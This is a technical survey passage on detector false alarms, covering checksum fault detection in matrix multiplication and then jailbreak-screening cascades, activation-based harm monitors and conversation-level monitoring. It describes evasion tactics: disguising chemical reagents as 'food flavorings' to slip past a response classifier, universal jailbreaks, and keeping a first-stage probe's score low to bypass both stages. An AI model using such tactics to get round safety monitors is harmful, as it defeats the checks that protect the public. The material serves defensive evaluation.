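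Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set the bfloat16 tolerance from measurements instead of a formula. The measurements came from 20,000 clean multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia T4, with each row checked separately. Khosla fitted a curve to the largest of the 80 million disagreements and extended it to estimate the size that only one clean multiplication in a million should exceed.

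At this threshold, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits, or 76 percent, which was below the 90 percent target Khosla had set before collecting any data. The check also caught 156 of 200 flips of the sign bit and 10 of 200 flips in the upper mantissa bits. It caught none of 600 faults in the lowest three mantissa bits, even when four bits flipped at once.

The size of the numbers explains this pattern. A typical output in these matrices is about 21, and the check flags a row when its total is off by more than about 13. Flipping a value's sign changes the total by twice that value, so the check should detect the flip when the value is above about 6.6 in magnitude. About 76 percent of values are that large, which is close to the 78 percent detection rate. A flip in the lowest mantissa bits changes a value by at most about 3 percent, so the check could detect it only in values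 above 400, and practically none are that large.

For bits 11 to 14, Khosla's detection rate was 83 percent, compared with 100 percent for V-ABFT, even though Khosla's threshold is much stricter than the tolerance of roughly 140 that the V-ABFT formula gives for the same matrices. This is probably because Khosla's faults included flips from 1 to 0. Bit 14 is 1 in every number of 2 or more, so flipping it reduces such a number almost to zero, and the check misses this change if the original value was below about 13.

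The false-alarm rate is probably higher than one in a million. In a pilot run of 2,000 clean multiplications, at least one produced a disagreement above the final threshold and would have caused a false alarm. If the rate were one in a million, the chance of that would be only 0.2 percent. The published median and percentiles, which go up to the 99.9th, match a bell curve to within 0.2 percent. If the match continues beyond that point, about 23 clean multiplications in a million would exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold by about 9 percent would reduce the rate to one in a million, but the detector would miss some faults it now catches.

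### False alarms over many checks

One inference involves many multiplications, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. The language model Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks, each with seven multiplications by weight matrices: four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward network. That makes 224 checks per pass, without the final output layer. If each check has a false-alarm rate of *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm in the pass is at most 224*f*, and for independent checks it is

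$$1-(1-f)^{224}.$$

With *f* = 3 in 100,000, the upper bound from the V-ABFT trials, both formulas give about 0.7 percent. A language model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so at this bound a 500-token answer could trigger more than three false alarms.

Testing whole answers gives a much better bound on the false-alarm rate. Altenbernd and colleagues applied V-ABFT to every linear layer of four language models, ran each model on 2,000 prompts, and found no false alarms in any fault-free run. With one such run per prompt and model, that is 8,000 answers, so the rate is probably below 0.04 percent per answer, however many checks each answer needed.

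They also tested a simpler rule that needs no tolerance for rounding. An entry of a matrix product cannot exceed the length of its input row times the length of its weight column. In the first example, the longest row, (3, 4), has length 5 and the longest column, (6, 8), has length 10, so no entry can be above 50. A fault that turns the 50 into 54 breaks this rule, but one that turns the 19 into 23 does not. The rule also raised no false alarms, and its detection rate on these models was 99 percent of V-ABFT's, with 87 percent less checking overhead. This suggests that V-ABFT also catches mostly enormous errors, because its tolerances are so wide. V-ABFT detects smaller errors on the small layer that assigns tokens to specialised subnetworks in Mixtral, and there the simpler rule's detection rate was only 55 percent of V-ABFT's.

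### Faults in the checker

A fault in the checking circuit itself can raise an alarm about a correct result. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, measured how often this happens. Their method uses a single checksum for an entire attention layer, which multiplies three matrices and rescales intermediate results. They simulated an accelerator chip and ran 10,000 trials for each of four language models, each flipping one random bit in the chip's registers, including the checker's.

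The check detected 96.9 to 98.9 percent of these faults. Another 0.6 to 2.7 percent struck the checksum registers and caused false alarms. These are percentages of injected faults, not of clean inferences. If one inference in a million has a fault, false alarms of this kind affect at most about 3 inferences in 100 million. The false-alarm share fell by about half each time the attention layer's width doubled, because the main circuit grew while the checker hardly did.

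False alarms of this kind occur only when there is a fault, so their share of all alarms doesn't grow as faults become rarer. If they were the only false alarms, 97 to 99 percent of alarms would be correct at any base rate. But rounding could also cause false alarms when there is no fault. Titopoulos and colleagues chose their tolerance by experiment on the layers they tested, and did not report a false-alarm rate for clean inferences.

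### Correct alarms about harmless faults

An alarm can be correct but unnecessary if the fault does not affect the network's output. In the tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, most injected bit flips did not change the text the model wrote, yet V-ABFT flagged some of these harmless flips. A checksum responds to the size of an error in one multiplication, and a hash responds to any change, whereas TERMon's flag rate rises with the damage to the network's answers.

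How much this matters depends on how often faults occur and how much computation recovery takes. After a checksum alarm, the system can repeat only the multiplication that triggered it, so the extra work is negligible when faults are rare.

Calculation errors are frequent on chips that run at a reduced voltage to save energy, so repeating a calculation after every error would use a non-negligible amount of energy. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for such chips that ignores small errors and repeats a multiplication only if it finds too many large ones. The arithmetic uses integers, so this tolerance serves to avoid unnecessary repeats, not to allow for rounding. Xie and colleagues set it to allow a small loss of quality, such as a drop of 0.5 percentage points in accuracy. Compared with earlier methods, this saved up to 35.8 percent of the energy for some multiplications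 but only 2 to 3 percent for the most sensitive ones. These come just before a normalization step, which rescales all values by their mean and spread, so one large error distorts every other value.

Designers can also leave out checks where errors do little harm. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found that layers with more outputs than inputs tend to dampen errors, and suggested using checksums only on the other layers. In Llama 3 8B, this would remove two of the seven checks in each block, leaving 160 per pass, and lower the upper bound on false alarms from 0.7 to 0.5 percent.

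However, Altenbernd and colleagues found that some flips in the lowest mantissa bits, which cause only small errors, escaped both of their checks and still changed the model's text. One reason is that a language model stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them for every later token, so a small error can affect the rest of the answer. When the team had the model recompute these results each time instead of storing them, fewer undetected faults changed the text.

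## Two-stage screening of language-model conversations

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help it would normally refuse, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. It is an adversarial text input, though it doesn't have to look normal to a person. A detector has to judge the content, and harmless questions about chemistry or biology can closely resemble harmful ones.

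*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens for jailbreaks with two detectors. The first checks every exchange (a user's prompt and the model's response), and the second, which uses much more compute, checks only the exchanges that the first flags.

### From separate classifiers to a cascade

The earlier system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the earlier system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Attackers then exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Some told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the output looked harmless to the response classifier, which never saw the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues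 therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with its prompt while the model is still writing. It needed 50 percent more computation than the two earlier classifiers combined.

A cascade reduces the compute needed for screening. In the first version, a small model screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent to a second model that used three times as much compute per exchange. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77 percent of that. Further savings therefore had to come mainly from reducing the first stage's compute.

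The final version uses a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations that Claude already produces in every layer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

One odd token could set off such a probe, so the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, and the probe keeps a running average in use. Training also gives the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. VoteAlign's extra training on the highest clean scores serves the same purpose.

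### Why the first stage can afford false alarms

When the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Each *z* is a logit, a score that is zero when the estimated probability of harm is 50 percent and rises with that probability. The system refuses if the final score exceeds a second threshold.

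Suppose the first threshold is 0 and the second is 2. An exchange with a probe score of 1 goes to the classifier. If the classifier's score is −3, the final score is −0.8 and the system lets the model's answer through. If it is 4, the final score is 2.35 and the system refuses. An exchange with a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of 0 has a final score of 2.2, so the system refuses even though the classifier's score is neutral. Unlike a plain AND rule between two detectors, this method lets a high probe score make up for a middling classifier score. But a refusal still requires the probe score to pass the first threshold and the final score to pass the second, so the second stage can only remove alarms.

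A false alarm at the first stage therefore costs some computation and doesn't affect the user unless the final score is also too high. This lets the designer set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks. In December 2025 the team ran the system in a shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The share of escalated exchanges that ended in refusal was

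$$\frac{0.05}{5.5} \approx 0.9\%,$$

or about one in 110. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. A system that refused everything above the first threshold would turn away the other 54,500 as well.

Running the compute-intensive second-stage classifier on 5.5 percent of exchanges instead of all of them cuts its compute use about 18-fold. In total, the system used about 40 times less compute than the baseline exchange classifier, partly because the newer second-stage model already needed only about a third as much compute to run.

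*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a different cascade at Google. The probe alone classifies cases with very high or very low scores, and a language model classifies the rest, about 8 percent of the total. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but the language model cannot correct a false alarm that has an extreme probe score.

### A refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate

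The 0.05 percent is a share of all queries, harmful ones included. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged queries were harmless, and a false-alarm rate requires that information. With base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*,

$$\text{refusal rate} = bD + (1-b)F.$$

Suppose the system refuses 0.05 percent of queries and detects 90 percent of attacks. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, correct refusals make up 0.009 percent of queries and false alarms 0.041 percent, so 18 percent of refusals are correct. If five queries in 10,000 are attacks, correct refusals make up 0.045 percent of queries, so 90 percent of refusals are correct.

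When attacks are rare, the refusal rate implies that the false-alarm rate *F* cannot be much above 0.05 percent. Anthropic goes further and calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own implementation of the older design, which refused only 0.073 percent of live queries. Compared with that figure, the drop is about a third.

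The table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the last-generation system.

| System | Relative cost | Refused live queries | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small first model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

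The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two before it, so its clearest advantage is that it needs less compute. However, the systems were measured at different times, and the traffic may have changed in between.

### Red-teaming and missed attacks

The last column comes from red-teaming, in which Anthropic paid outsiders up to $35,000 to break the safeguards. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many questions. The eight target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

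Against the final system, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. This is the lowest rate in the table, but it is based on a single discovery. If the last-generation and final systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the final system about 15 percent of the time. The team also replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards between the two tests.

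A universal jailbreak may exist even if participants in such a programme don't find one. Participants had also found none that got all eight questions answered against the earlier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

As in the Delft scheme, the second stage never evaluates an attack that the first stage misses. If the probe escalated 95 percent of attacks, even a perfect second stage could not raise detection above 95 percent. An adaptive attacker only has to keep the probe's score below the first threshold to evade both stages.

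In a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, about 1.4 percent succeeded against the probe alone when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold that escalates 5.5 percent of traffic is probably looser, so the probe should miss fewer attacks. But the people who wrote those attempts were not trying to evade this probe.

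An operator could estimate the probe's misses by also sending a random sample of unescalated exchanges to the second stage. Sampling 1 percent of them would raise the share of traffic that stage handles only from 5.5 to 6.4 percent. The sample would reveal misses that the stronger classifier recognises, but not attacks that evade both the probe and the classifier.

### Harm monitors at a matched false-alarm rate

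A language model that refuses harmful requests is already a detector, so a separate monitor is useful only if it adds something to the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 open models. One of the monitors was Latent Guard, which compares the model's activations at the last token of a request with the average activations for harmful and for harmless requests.

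On 600 held-out prompts from the original sources, the activation monitors separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of at least 0.998. The team then tested the monitors on 1,712 harmful requests that had new wording, a persuasive justification or a jailbreak-style wrapper, and on 536 harmless requests that sounded alarming or had the same kind of wrapper. In one of the harmless requests, the user asks for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay.

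A model's refusals have no adjustable threshold, so they give only one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. The median model refused 4.5 percent of the harmless reworded prompts and 32 percent of the harmful ones. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 24. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

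| Detector | AUROC, reworded prompts | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.779 | 43.9% |

When it used activations from the end of the request, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and it did not catch more in any of them. Its score improved greatly with activations from just before the reply, but those already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. When two models disagreed about whether to refuse a prompt, Latent Guard's score for each tended to match that model's decision.

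The version with the highest detection rate is a poor backup for the model. At the median, it flagged 94 percent of the harmful prompts that the model refused, but only 18 percent of those the model answered. Some of the flagged prompts counted as answered may have been refused, because the team identified refusals by searching for set phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals that used different wording.

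The choice of harmless prompts for setting thresholds matters as much as the choice of monitor. When the team set thresholds on the original prompts instead, for a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, the linear probe flagged 72 to 79 percent of the persuasive and jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35 percent of the harmless reworded prompts, compared with 30 percent for Latent Guard and 37 percent for Llama Guard 3.

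Mishra and colleagues tested simpler monitors, on prompts alone and on models with at most 32 billion parameters, so these results do not directly apply to Anthropic's probe, which combines all layers and also monitors the response. But the warning about harmless test data is relevant, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. A threshold set on everyday conversations may therefore cause a higher-than-average refusal rate for chemists and biologists.

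### What AUROC leaves out

Latent Guard's AUROC fell from at least 0.998 on the original prompts to 0.62 on the reworded ones. AUROC depends on the inputs as well as the detector, so a near-perfect value on familiar prompts doesn't establish how well the detector will rank unfamiliar ones.

Even on the same prompts, AUROC doesn't determine the detection rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. The linear probe and Llama Guard 3 have nearly equal AUROCs, 0.809 and 0.811, but Llama Guard 3 caught eight percentage points more harmful prompts. False-alarm rates up to 4.5 percent contribute at most 0.045 to the area under the ROC curve, so a detector that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.955. At the 0.05 percent that Anthropic's system refuses, a detector could have an AUROC of 0.9995 and catch nothing.

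An experiment in Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, came close to this extreme. AI agents read tool results that contained planted instructions, and monitors used the agents' activations to predict whether they would obey. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give at most 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10 percent false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent on the test cases.

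Optimising AUROC can also lead a designer to the worse detector. In another experiment, Gao retrained a monitor to do well specifically at false-alarm rates below 10 percent. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. The result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already examined. A version optimised for 5 percent false alarms made detection worse.

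### False alarms over a conversation

A monitor that checks every step of a conversation has many chances to raise a false alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define the risk for the conversation as a whole. Their score *s<sub>t</sub>* estimates how safe the output is at step *t*, so low scores are suspicious. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score falls below a threshold λ, and the false-alarm risk is

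$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{some step } t \text{ has } s_t < \lambda \mid \text{the conversation is safe}).$$

One low score is enough to flag the conversation, however normal the other steps look. If each of *n* steps has a false-alarm rate of *p* and the steps are independent, the risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, as for repeated checksums within one inference. Gao gives an example with *p* = 5 percent:

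| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Steps in a real conversation are seldom independent. For example, a chat about poisons in detective novels may look suspicious throughout. Without independence, the risk that a safe conversation triggers at least one false alarm can range from *p*, if the same conversations trigger false alarms at every step, to *np*, if no safe conversation has more than one. For 20 steps with a 5 percent false-alarm rate at each step, the range is 5 to 100 percent.

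To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent over 20 independent steps, the designer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26 percent per step. For the bell-curve detector with 90 percent detection at 17 percent false alarms, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.26 percent cuts detection from 72 to 29 percent per step. The chance of detection also grows over a conversation, but only with each harmful step. The stricter detector would catch 29 percent of conversations with one harmful step and, if the steps were independent, about 82 percent of those with five.

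Schirmer and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by calibrating on whole conversations. The designer takes the lowest score in each safe conversation and sets λ so that few of these minimums fall below it. If *k* of *n* safe conversations would trigger an alarm, their simpler rule requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the permitted risk. With 100 conversations and a limit of 5 percent, *k* can be at most 4. This keeps the risk within the limit on average over possible calibration samples, whereas VoteAlign's stricter rule, which would allow only one, keeps it there for at least 95 percent of samples. Both guarantees require future conversations to resemble the calibration ones, including in length. A threshold set on ten-step chats would probably cause too many false alarms in an agent's session of several hundred steps.

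A step can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a complete reply, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated. A rate of 0.05 percent per token would flag 39 percent of harmless 1,000-token answers if tokens were independent. The 0.05 percent rate for Anthropic's cascade is per query, so a session of 20 queries would have at most a 1 percent chance of a refusal on average. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. Those safeguards also cover more topics, and Anthropic tuned them to be cautious. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives.

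A detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate are sometimes measured over different units. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that checks every token of an AI agent's session for help with cyberattacks. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions and report that it detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks (single requests, actions or explanations within a session).

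Suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions are harmful and contain 100 harmful chunks in total. The probe would flag about 93 of those chunks and up to 50 harmless sessions. With 50 false alarms, at most 10 of 60 flagged sessions would be harmful, a precision of 17 percent. Dividing 93 by 143 would give 65 percent, but that mixes chunks with sessions.
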